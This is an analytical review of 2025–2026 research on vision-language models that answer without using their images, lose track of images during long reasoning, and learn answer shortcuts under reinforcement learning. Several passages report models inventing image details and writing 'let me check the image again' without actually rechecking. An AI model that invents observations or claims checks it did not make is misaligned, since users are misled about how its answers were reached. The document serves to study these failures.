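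Yet the models could do without much of the picture. Deleting a random three-quarters of the image tokens lowered two of the models' scores by only about three points. This is weak evidence by itself, as Lan and colleagues point out, because the image encoder has already spread information between tokens by then. They therefore edited the photographs for questions whose right answer was "yes". When they blacked out the object in the question, the models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time, perhaps partly because the outline remained. When they blacked out the whole box around it, the models did so 44% to 84% of the time. Finally, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The right answer was now "no", but six models answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

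A language prior does not explain this well. Lan and colleagues measured each model's preference as log p(yes) − log p(no), which was near zero without an image and clearly positive for the image with the swapped object. The rest of the scene must have pushed the models towards "yes", much as a racket suggests tennis. The models used the image but relied on the wrong part, which a test that removes the whole image cannot detect.

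A familiar picture can also prompt a memorised answer. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered classic optical illusions so that the usual answer became wrong. Models often gave the usual answer anyway, although people could easily see the change.

### One mirage or two

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that the mirage effect combines two failures. In *textual bias*, the model works out the answer from the words without engaging with visual content. In the *spurious image* failure, the question evokes a false picture inside the model, which then answers as though it had seen an image. Rewording a benchmark could remove the clues behind textual bias, but it would probably not stop a model from forming a spurious image.

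They looked for traces of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, while the images were present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not see an image when none was given. They then reworded questions until they had one answer of each kind for the same question and image, and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to tell the two kinds apart.

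On these pairs, a linear classifier was right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 45% to 67% for a classifier that used only the words of the responses. Accuracy was highest on VQA-RAD, where the questions are short and contain few clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages there are mostly spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix both kinds, which makes classification harder.

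To support this they measured how much a question helps the model before any image, with a *Prior Harnessing Index*:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, an MMMU-Pro question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely as the empty prompt did, while a VQA-RAD question made it about a third less likely.

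The index does show that VQA-RAD offers this model few useful clues, but inferring a false inner picture from that is speculative, and Ben-Levi and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Their labels also assume part of what is in question, since a model that reads an X-ray correctly still counts as mirage-like if it would have guessed the same answer. One of their results is evidence against the account. If two mechanisms were blurring the signal, it should have become sharper after training on only the questions that people could answer without the image, or only those they could not, but it did not. An experiment that altered the supposed inner picture and changed the answer would be much stronger evidence.

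### Models released since the summer

Newer models still answer without their images. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, 1,116 questions about laboratory results. Overall accuracy was 35.5% with the images and 21.0% without, a mirage score of 59%, although the benchmark's creators had tried to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone. Only 9.2% of the answers without images mentioned that anything was missing, but the models were asked for an answer, so this figure is not directly comparable with the rates on Phantom-0.

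GPT-6 Astra's results were very different on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which asks for free-form answers about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. The model scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them, a mirage score of 12%. It answered only four of the 522 questions correctly in all three blind attempts. Its correct blind answers were mostly to two-option questions, where it picked one option and invented details to support it. It still described pictures it had not been given, but this earned it few points.

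The mirage score therefore depends heavily on the questions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* found the same with one older model, Gemma 3, which kept about three-quarters of its accuracy without images on one set of free-form questions and scored zero on another. A low score without images also doesn't mean that a model sees well. People scored 93.1% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Of 8,573 wrong answers that models gave with the pictures and videos present, it attributes 53% to misreading or missing something visible.

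Training can teach models to report that an image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that such training reduced mirage rates across ten base models from 45%–88% to 3%–18%, though the trained models also declined some questions about valid images. They no longer described blank images. Most of the remaining mirages occurred when a model received a scan of the right kind that did not match the question.

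## Longer reasoning: what happens to perception as the chain of thought grows

Asadi and colleagues did not settle whether a long chain of thought makes a model rely more or less on the image. As the chain grows, the model has more of its own text to draw on, while the image stays the same size. Researchers have tested the effect on perception by measuring accuracy at different chain lengths, and later by swapping the image or cutting off access to it partway through the chain.

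### Reasoning models and the models they came from

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models, with either 3 billion or 7 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model from which all eight were built. On five sets of questions that test perception more than deduction, every reasoning model did worse than its base model. The drop was smaller for models whose further training was reinforcement learning alone than for those that had first learned to imitate written reasoning.

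This comparison can't separate the reasoning from the training. Much of the extra training was on mathematics, which could have weakened perception even if the models had then answered in one word. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the length of the reasoning within the same model, in three ways:

1. They capped the number of tokens the model could spend on reasoning.
2. They stopped the model partway and added the word "Wait", which made it continue.
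3. They averaged the model's internal states over long chains and over short ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing:

S(steered) = S + α × [S(long) − S(short)]

A positive α lengthens the chain and a negative one shortens it. Long chains tend to come from hard questions, so the difference between the two averages may encode difficulty or doubt as well as length. A token cap avoids this problem but can cut the model off before the reasoning is finished.

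All three methods showed broadly the same pattern, with accuracy rising as the chains got longer and then falling. Longer chains helped on mathematics questions, while short or moderate ones worked best on perception questions. Leaving the reasoning block empty also lowered accuracy on both kinds of question, so less reasoning is not always better for these models. But an empty block is an unusual input for a model that has learned to fill it, which could explain part of the loss.

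To compare models across lengths, Liu and colleagues built RH-Bench, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions. Their summary score, RH-AUC, is the area under a curve that plots perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy, with one point for each length and both accuracies rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model's rescaled reasoning scores are 0, 0.7 and 1 at three lengths, and its perception scores are 0.6, 1 and 0. The area is

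0.7 × (0.6 + 1)/2 + 0.3 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.71

The rescaling makes the score hard to use for ranking models. ThinkLite-VL-7B beat Ocean-R1-3B by 10.5 points on perception and 4.8 on reasoning, but its RH-AUC was slightly lower (0.52 against 0.53). The score seems to reflect the shape of a model's curve more than how often the model is right. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone had higher scores on average, but only two of the six 7B models had gone through the imitation stage, and the models also differed in their training data. Liu and colleagues call their conclusions about training observational, and every model they tested comes from one base family.

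A cleaner way to isolate the reasoning is to change only the prompt. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, did this with 14 models that had no special training in long reasoning, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1. They asked each model to answer either directly or after thinking step by step, on 12 kinds of task. These are some of the average changes that reasoning produced, in points:

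| Task | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating a described object | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, larger models tended to gain and smaller ones often lost.

The trade-off that Liu and colleagues found also appears when the same model answers in two ways, so it is not just a side effect of extra training. But it isn't universal. In a study that included eight reasoning models, Jin and colleagues also compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions. Five open models gained little on average, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved on many reasoning tasks, including a gain of 24.7 points on algorithmic problems.

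A model that loses four or five points on counting may still be using the image. It may have listed the objects one by one from the picture and left one out. To find out where in the chain errors begin, researchers have to interrupt the reasoning.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three open reasoning models (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) at commas, full stops and line breaks, and told them to answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off or declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled nearly all of the earlier gain.

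They then had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers that Vision-R1 gave after full reasoning. It classed 55.23% as perception errors, such as misreading a chart, 33.05% as logic errors, and the remaining 12% or so as knowledge errors. Many of the perception errors were "recoverable", meaning that the model had given the right answer when its reasoning was stopped at some earlier point.

The paper puts the recoverable share at 32.35% but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of perception errors or of all errors. In the first case, about two-thirds of perception errors were present at every stopping point. In the second, about 59% of perception errors (32.35 ÷ 55.23) were recoverable. The second reading better fits the paper's introduction, which says that a shorter chain could correct most perception errors.

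On either reading, Tian and colleagues warn that the measure is loose, because it draws on a whole series of early answers and not on one. A model gets several chances, and a single right answer counts. Suppose a question has four options and the model guesses afresh at each of five stops. The chance that at least one guess is right is

1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%

A model that guessed independently at each stopping point could appear to have reached the correct answer and then lost it. Real answers at neighbouring stopping points are much more alike than independent guesses, so luck will explain fewer such cases in real models, but still some.

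The measure also leaves out questions that went from wrong to right and counts only those that went from right to wrong. Early stopping would mean picking a stopping point without knowing the answer, which would lose some answers that only longer reasoning gets right. The two-point fall from the peak is a better estimate of what a well-chosen stopping point could gain on those tests, and it is much smaller than "a third of perception errors" suggests.

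Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to visual forgetting, a growing neglect of the image. In an example from Vision-R1, the share of attention on the image fell steadily until almost nothing was left. They tried two remedies, each at four points along the chain. One was *visual replay*, which inserts the image again. The other inserts a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both made attention to the image jump, and both reduced the late decline in accuracy. Visual replay did better, finishing about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning on average. (They went on to develop a training method, VAPO, with the same aim.)

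This is reasonable evidence that access to the image late in the chain helps, but it is too little to establish that forgetting is the fundamental cause, as they conclude. A gain of 1.5 points would leave most perception errors uncorrected. Replay also lets the model encode the image with more context. In a typical VLM the image comes before the question, so the network encodes it without access to the question's words. A second copy, placed after the question and some of the reasoning, can be encoded using both. Some of the gain may come from this better-informed encoding, which could help even a model that had forgotten nothing.

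### Swapping the image after the model has reasoned

Reasoning models often say they will look at the picture again. Jin and colleagues divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark sentences that question the image ("Let me double-check the image") and sentences that question the argument. Those about the image became steadily rarer along the chain, while those about the argument peaked in the middle. When the researchers hid crucial parts of the pictures behind mosaics, the models wrote more sentences of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer, which raises the question of whether these sentences have any effect.

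Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested this with a method they call VisualSwap. They assembled 800 pairs of similar images from four benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, so that one question fits both images of a pair but has different answers. Five volunteers, who each received 50 pairs, found the relevant difference every time. One pair works as follows:

1. The first figure shows two parallel lines, AB and CD, which a third line crosses at E and F. The angle at F is 60°. A line EG cuts the angle BEF in half, and the question asks for the angle between EG and CD.
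2. The model reasons correctly. Angle BEF is 180° − 60° = 120°, half of that is 60°, and the requested angle is equal to this half. It answers 60°.
3. The researchers add the words "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the end of the model's reasoning, as though the model had written them. At the same moment they replace the figure with one in which the angle at F is 50°.
4. The model continues. The right answer is now (180° − 50°) ÷ 2 = 65°, but the model repeats that the angle is 60° and gives its old answer.

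The model has full access to the new image at this point. Shi and colleagues run the whole input through the network again with the new image in place, so the only remaining trace of the old one is the model's own description of it.

They tested 15 open models. In the table, "alone" is the accuracy on the second image when the model starts fresh, and "swapped" is the accuracy after the procedure above. "Instruct" models are the ordinary versions, and "thinking" models have been trained to reason at length. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and a figure such as A22B gives the number of parameters active for each token. Scores are percentages.

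| Model | Instruct, alone | Instruct, swapped | Thinking, alone | Thinking, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.5 | 46.6 | 75.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.5 | 61.8 | 81.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 72.5 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 82.8 | 61.3 | 84.4 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 57.0 | 29.0 | 76.0 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 46.3 | 21.4 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B; OpenVLThinker-7B | 49.5 | 29.4 | 47.5 | 28.6 |
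| Qwen2.5-VL-7B; VL-Rethinker-7B | 49.5 | 29.4 | 51.3 | 27.5 |

The paper's headline result is that the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 88.8% to 34.1% accuracy, a drop of about 55 points. The 88.8% matches its accuracy on the first image of each pair. It scored 84.4% on the second image, so a fairer figure for the drop is about 50 points, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Larger models did no better, and most thinking models lost far more than their instruct versions. The two thinking models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B are exceptions. They lost 19 and 24 points, while the base model lost 20.

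The failure also occurs without the inserted sentence. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking wrote similar remarks unprompted in 97% of its answers, and when the researchers swapped the image at one of those points, it scored 35.3%. Even when the new image was completely unrelated, the model failed to detect the change about two-thirds of the time.

A user request to check the image again had a very different effect. The researchers ended the model's response and added the request as a new message, leaving the image, question and earlier reasoning unchanged. Accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, slightly above the score on the second image alone. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking recovered less, from 36.6% to 67.5%. Both models can therefore use the new image, even with a long, misleading text in their context.

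Shi and colleagues also tested which part of the user's message mattered. Adding only the markers that separate speakers' turns raised the larger model's score to just 37.9%. A strangely worded warning that the image no longer matched, placed inside the model's own response, raised it to 47.8%. The full recovery needed both a new turn and a meaningful request.

In ordinary use nobody replaces the image halfway through an answer, so a model can usually rely on its earlier reading of it. The swap test therefore doesn't measure how often models go wrong in practice. It does show that the sentence "let me check the image again" is no evidence that the model checked. A reader deciding how far to trust an answer should give such sentences no weight, at least for the models tested.

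Shi and colleagues could not run this test on closed models such as GPT and Gemini, because it requires writing inside the model's own response, and these models' APIs let users control only the user's side of the conversation. Some companies also hide the raw reasoning. The researchers could run only the version with a user request, on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using Google's summary of its reasoning. The model scored 86.1%, against 88.5% in the ordinary test. It is unknown whether the model's own remarks about rechecking would have worked any better.

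One more result bears on whether length itself is the problem. The researchers kept only part of the original reasoning before the swap. On the MathVerse questions, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored as follows:

| Reasoning kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.5 |
| First quarter | 58.5 |
| First half | 39.0 |
| First three-quarters | 27.0 |
| All | 22.5 |

Accuracy fell as the amount of text increased, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the image gradually loses influence over the model in long chains. But the first quarter of the text caused about half of the total loss, and the last quarter added less than five points. Reasoning models usually write down early what they read from a figure, so the loss may come from a few written facts, such as "angle 1 is 60°". This explanation fits the pattern at least as well as a gradual loss of the image's influence.

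### Blocking attention to the image during the answer

If written facts can replace the image, a model should need the image only until it has written them. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this, mainly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and repeated some of the tests on the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.

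Their method sets attention from chosen tokens to the image tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that it still adds up to 1. Everything the network computed before that point stays in place. The cost of the block is

loss = accuracy with access − accuracy without access

In the first test, the model saw simple pictures of six or seven coloured shapes and was asked how many had a certain colour. When it answered directly, blocking its access to the image during the answer did not lower accuracy, but blocking access while it processed the question did. So for direct answers, the visual information has already moved into the question's tokens by the time the answer begins.

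The results were different when the model wrote up to 120 words of reasoning. Blocking its access to the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on a set of 50 pictures. Blocking it after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by about two-thirds as much, and after 64 tokens the drop was small. The pattern was similar on TallyQA, a set of counting questions about real photographs, except that blocking access after 32 tokens no longer lowered accuracy.

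Reasoning made the model depend on the image for longer, contrary to what "more thinking, less seeing" would suggest. The instruction to reason did not cause this, because when Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction but forced the model to answer at once, the block did not hurt performance.

To find out what ends the dependence, they used a task in two steps. The model first says which quarter of a picture contains, for example, the only red triangle. It then has to count the blue objects in that quarter, which holds two other shapes. The count depends on the colours of those two shapes, and the first answer doesn't mention them. The researchers placed the block at a different token in each response, according to what the model had written so far:

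| Moment of the block | Loss |
|---|---|
| Just before the model names the colour of another shape | 16.7 points |
| Just after it has written all the colours it needs | 0.0 points |

They also replaced the stored information about the picture with information from a recoloured version, in which the right count was different. The model's answers shifted towards the new count when the replacement was made before the model had written the colours, but not when it was made afterwards. The shift rules out that blocking simply confuses the model, because confusion would not push answers towards one particular number.

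Supplying the colours as text had the same effect as letting the model write them. The block did not reduce accuracy when the prompt listed all the objects with their colours, but it still did when the list left out the colours. Its effect depended on whether the text contained the facts that the question needed.

Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of reasoning in two conditions and then blocked the image. The model lost 6 points when it had processed the question with access to the image and 14 when it had not. Identical text can therefore accompany different internal states, some of which hold more visual information than others.

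The paper acknowledges limits to these results. A model that has written all the colours may also have settled on its answer, so the writing itself may not be what removes the need for the image. The before-and-after test covers only one model and one artificial task. 120 words is also very short compared with the chains that current reasoning models produce, so a late return to the image in a long proof could look quite different.

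### The share of attention as evidence of forgetting

Much of the case for visual forgetting rests on the finding, reported by Liu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, that the share of attention on the image shrinks as the reasoning continues. But the weights that a token gives to all earlier tokens must add up to 1, so some of this decline occurs because the image's share tends to shrink as more text tokens are added.

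Suppose the input has 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens, and that each text token attracts ten times as much weight as each image token. After n tokens of reasoning, the image's share is

1,000 ÷ [1,000 + 10 × (100 + n)]

The image's share of attention starts at 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 50%. After 900 tokens of reasoning it is 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or 9%, and after 1,900 it is below 5%. The share falls because the amount of text grows, while the preference for text over image stays the same.

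This dilution may still matter, since each token takes less from the image as the image's share of attention shrinks. But a falling share doesn't by itself show that the model has changed how it treats the image, because dilution alone would also lower it. A better measure would compare the observed decline with the decline that dilution alone predicts.

Shi and colleagues compare the effects of a user's request and the model's own remark in contexts of almost equal length, so dilution plays little part in the difference. They report that attention to the image rises about twice as much after the user's request, mostly because the two rises start from different levels. In the four layers they measured in Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the *level* of attention after the request was only 1% to 29% higher than after the remark. Accuracy was 85.4% after the request and 34.1% after the remark. Such a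 small difference in average attention is unlikely to explain such a large difference in accuracy. A few specialised parts of the network may account for the accuracy gap, and an average would hide them.

Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking after a swap raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is their best evidence that attention matters, and it shows that a lack of attention causes some of the failure. The model still scored 21 points below its accuracy on the second image alone.

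The experiment by Osaka and colleagues shows why a decline in attention to the image need not be a fault. Once the model had written down the colours it needed, cutting its attention to the image to zero changed nothing, because it could rely on its notes. The same reliance causes the failure in the swap test, where the notes describe an image that is no longer there. Attention to the image can be low in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention on the image or on the model's access to it.

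On this evidence, models come to rely less on the image during a chain of thought, but the text already written is a better guide to when that happens than the number of tokens, which predicts it poorly. This would also explain why showing the image again helps so little on average. If most of what the model wrote about the image is adequate, showing it again can help only in the minority of cases where the first reading was wrong or left something out.

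### Errors that start in the text

If a model's answer follows its written reasoning, the next question is how mistakes get into that reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) doubt that fading attention to the image distinguishes reasoning models, because researchers had found the same decline in models that don't reason at length. They split the reasoning chains of R1-OneVision-7B into steps and labelled each step as ordinary or associative. An associative step moves from one idea to the next without returning to the image. Invented content was about five times as frequent in associative steps as in ordinary ones.

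The labeling method may partly explain that ratio. GPT-5 drafted the labels and three people checked them, and any annotator is likely to see a step as associative if it mentions something absent from the picture. The result still suggests that errors cluster in certain steps and don't simply build up with length.

Errors in the reasoning usually appear in the answer too. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined image descriptions by R1-OneVision and MM-Eureka, two reasoning models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. When the chain of thought mentioned objects that were not in the picture, most of the final answers did too, and when it didn't, the answers almost never did. Fang and colleagues call the link causal, but a cluttered photograph could produce errors in both places independently. The swap test is stronger evidence that text drives the answer,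 because the researchers controlled whether the text fitted the image.

Long reasoning can also add errors when there is no image to forget. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested models in small simulated worlds, on chess positions and on records of computer sessions. All of the observations are text. A room, for example, appears as a list of objects or as a map made of typed characters. A "perceptual" question in this benchmark asks for something stated directly in the current observation, and a "causal" question asks what would happen next, such as which tiles will still be passable after a flood has spread. These are the error rates of two Claude models without and with extended thinking, in per cent:

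| Questions | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, thinking | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms, perceptual | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Simulated rooms, causal | 19.7 | 24.0 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| Simulated rooms, all | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Chess, perceptual | 33.3 | 10.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Chess, causal | 49.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Chess, all | 39.7 | 19.8 | 33.3 | 24.7 |

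In the simulated rooms, thinking made the models slightly better at reporting what was in front of them and worse at predicting what would happen next. The researchers suggest that prediction gives a reasoning model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate states. They also liken the result to the findings on vision-language models, but the likeness is limited because the perceptual questions, the closest counterpart to looking at a picture, are the ones that improved. Reading a typed list is much easier than reading a photograph, and a model can copy an entry from the list word for word into its reasoning.

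The causal errors increased with thinking even though there was no image, so visual forgetting cannot explain them. Some of the late errors in image tasks may have the same cause. The effect depends on the task. In chess, thinking reduced both kinds of error, and on the computer records Sonnet 4.6 improved steadily from 79.2% correct with no thinking to 86.2% with the maximum thinking budget.

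## Reinforcement learning on image questions and in simulated environments

The reinforcement learning used to train most open reasoning models could weaken visual grounding, whatever the length of their reasoning. It rewards correct final answers, and a model can reach many of them without using the image.

### How GRPO treats a lucky guess

GRPO's score for response i, relative to the group of responses sampled for the same question, is its *advantage*:

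A(i) = (R(i) − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *MIRL* (2026) computes the standard deviation by dividing by the group size, and the example below does the same.

Suppose the question is a geometry problem with a blank image in place of the figure, and the model samples five responses. Four are wrong. The fifth invents a 30° angle, and 30 happens to be the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2, and

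standard deviation = √[(0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) ÷ 5] = 0.4

The lucky response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 2, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = −0.5. The update raises the probability of the whole lucky response, including its description of an angle that isn't in the image.

Now suppose the model has the figure and four of its five responses are right. Each correct response gets an advantage of only 0.5. In general, if a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of √[(1 − p) ÷ p], which is larger when correct responses are rarer. If all five responses are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

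The reward depends only on the final answer. If the model reads 30° off the figure in one response and guesses 30° in another because textbook triangles often have that angle, both responses receive a reward of 1 and the same advantage. Over many problems, reading the figure brings more reward than guessing only if the model reads figures more accurately than it guesses.

The rest of the method doesn't change this. As Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, GRPO maximises the group average of

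min[r × A, clip(r) × A] − β × (drift from the starting model)

Here r is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function keeps r close to 1, so one lucky response cannot change the model too much in a single update. β sets the penalty for drift. No term measures whether the image affected the answer.

The effects of rewarding lucky guesses partly cancel across problems. If the answer is 30 for one problem and 45 for the next, the rewards push the model towards different numbers. Over thousands of problems, training reinforces whatever the successful responses have in common. This may be a favourite answer, but it may also be sound algebra, which still helps when the figures are restored.

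Models can earn many rewards of this kind on training sets. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, without seeing the videos, correctly answered 30.9% of the 263,071 questions in a set used to train video models. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which GRPO also rewards.

### Geometry problems without their figures

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of this training needs images at all. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K, which has about 2,100 training problems, sampling five responses per problem. In separate runs they left the figures alone, replaced them all with blank images, replaced each with a random figure from the dataset, or kept the figures but removed the text of the problem. They then tested every model with the correct images on four benchmarks of visual mathematics. These are the average scores, in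 per cent:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Correct figures | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random figures | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Problem text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

Training on blank images gave the small model half the improvement that correct figures gave, and the larger 7B model 86% of it. The 7B model did best with random figures, but by only 0.7 points, and that lead comes from two of the four benchmarks. On a third, MathVision, the model trained on random figures scored slightly below the untrained one. It is safer to conclude that correct figures made no clear difference to the 7B model.

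The 7B model guessed correctly often enough to learn from its lucky answers. Before training, it solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems with blank images. If its chance of success were the same on every problem, about 40% of groups of five responses would contain at least one correct response.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning leads models to rely more heavily on textual priors, but their scores with blank test images don't support this. If anything, the trained models depended slightly more on the images at test time. Blanking the images lowered the untrained 7B model's score by 21.7 points and lowered the score of the one trained on correct figures by 22.8. For the 3B model, the drop grew from 15.9 points to 18.6 with training.

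A better explanation is that the training mostly improved how well the models use information once they have it. MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks, varies how much of a problem's information is in the text rather than the figure. Training on correct figures raised the 7B model's score by 5.0 points on versions with most of the information in the text, but by only 1.7 points on versions with most of it in the figure.

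*Same Reward, Different Skills* repeats the experiment with three runs per condition and examines more closely what improves. On the Geometry3K test, the untrained 3B model scored 17.5%. Training with correct figures added 23.8 points, and training with grey images added 12.5. At 7B, training with grey images recovered 78% of the gain from correct figures. But when the 3B models were tested without images, no kind of training added more than five points. Training with grey images had therefore improved the models' ability to solve problems with figures, even though the training included none. Better formatting explains little of this improvement, because the share recovered was about the same on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer.

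The paper then separates two visual skills, reading a value from a plot and finding the right point to read. In the first task, an arrow marks the point and the model reads its value. In the second, the question only names the point, so the model has to find it first. Each question comes with two pictures that have different answers, and the model must get both right. Training the 3B models on Geometry3K raised scores on the first task by 14.3 points with correct figures and 13.8 with grey images. Scores on the second task rose by only 1.8 points with correct figures and fell by 2.8 with grey images.

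Longer training made the models worse at finding named points, even when they trained on correct figures. In two runs of 400 steps, accuracy at this task fell from 45.5% to about 41%, while the Geometry3K score rose from 17.5% to about 44%. Anyone checking only the Geometry3K score would have missed the decline. These runs also trained the vision encoder, which turns the image into tokens, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. In the shorter 7B comparison, training on correct figures improved accuracy at finding points by 3.5 points, so reinforcement learning does not always cause this loss.

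### Medical questions and swapped images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) reports a stronger sign of damage. It compares three public versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one trained the same way on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with the correct image, a grey image, and a random image from the same benchmark.

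Their *image sensitivity* is the percentage of answers that change when the random image replaces the correct one. They also checked whether the model's reasoning made a *visual claim*, meaning that it described something in the image that the question had not mentioned.

| Measure, in per cent | Original | Trained on text | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correct image | 56.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
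| Accuracy, grey image | 43.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2 | 50.0 | 39.8 |
| Visual claim, but same answer after the swap (all responses) | 38 | 40 | 43 |
| The same, among responses with a visual claim | 54.5 | 53.4 | 60.9 |

Training on images led to nine more correct answers out of 400, but about 34 fewer answers changed when the image did. The drop in sensitivity to the image is therefore better supported than the gain in accuracy. Before any medical training, 38% of responses already combined a visual claim with an unchanged answer, so the share after training is less striking than it sounds.

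Zafar and colleagues call these claims ungrounded, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that, since the right answer may be the same for both images. Without a control like the agreeing X-rays that Lotfinia and colleagues used, some of the fall in sensitivity could simply be due to the model's answers becoming steadier.

The evidence of a shortcut is stronger on PMC-VQA itself. Training on its images raised accuracy by 7 points with the correct image (50% to 57%), but by 19 points with either a grey image (29% to 48%) or a random one (25% to 44%). The model evidently learned how this dataset's questions tend to be answered, which is the same kind of language prior seen in 2015, now learned through a reward. On VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, accuracy rose from 54% to 63% with the correct image and stayed at 44% with a grey one, so that gain depended on the image, although sensitivity fell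 there too.

Two of the paper's other headline results are weak. The text-trained model kept 81% of its VQA-RAD accuracy with grey images, but so did the original model (44 ÷ 54). The text-trained model also scored higher with random images (65%) than with correct ones (56%) on PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope slides. With only 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

The text-trained model's sensitivity did not fall, so reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Practising on image questions with guessable answers is a more likely cause, though the two models' training questions also differed in content.

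### Misleading captions and false starts

If training makes a model rely more on text, a false sentence should easily mislead it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with simple spatial questions, such as which side of an object faces the camera. They either put a false caption before the question or began the model's chain of thought with a false statement.

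Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. After a false start, two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, gave the right option a probability close to zero. Adding a few words of doubt after the caption, such as "but I could be wrong", recovered much of the loss, so the models had not lost access to the answer. When "I'm not sure" was offered as an extra option, the models seldom chose it and accuracy mostly fell.

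OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two Gemini models were much harder to mislead. The comparison is not quite equal, because the researchers couldn't insert the false statement into these models' reasoning and had to insist in the prompt that the models start from it. Nobody outside the companies knows what training made the difference, but the result shows that a model can reason at length and still resist a false caption.

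Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about 47,000 spatial and counting questions. Accuracy rose during training, even on questions with misleading text, which seems at odds with the paper's summary that the training can erode robustness. Models trained without special data still lost a lot of accuracy when a caption was false. Mixing true and false captions into the training questions brought accuracy with false captions close to its normal level, but helped less against false starts. The researchers also warn that runs with different random seeds sometimes differed more than runs with different data. The 0.7-point lead of random figures in geometry is therefore weak evidence.

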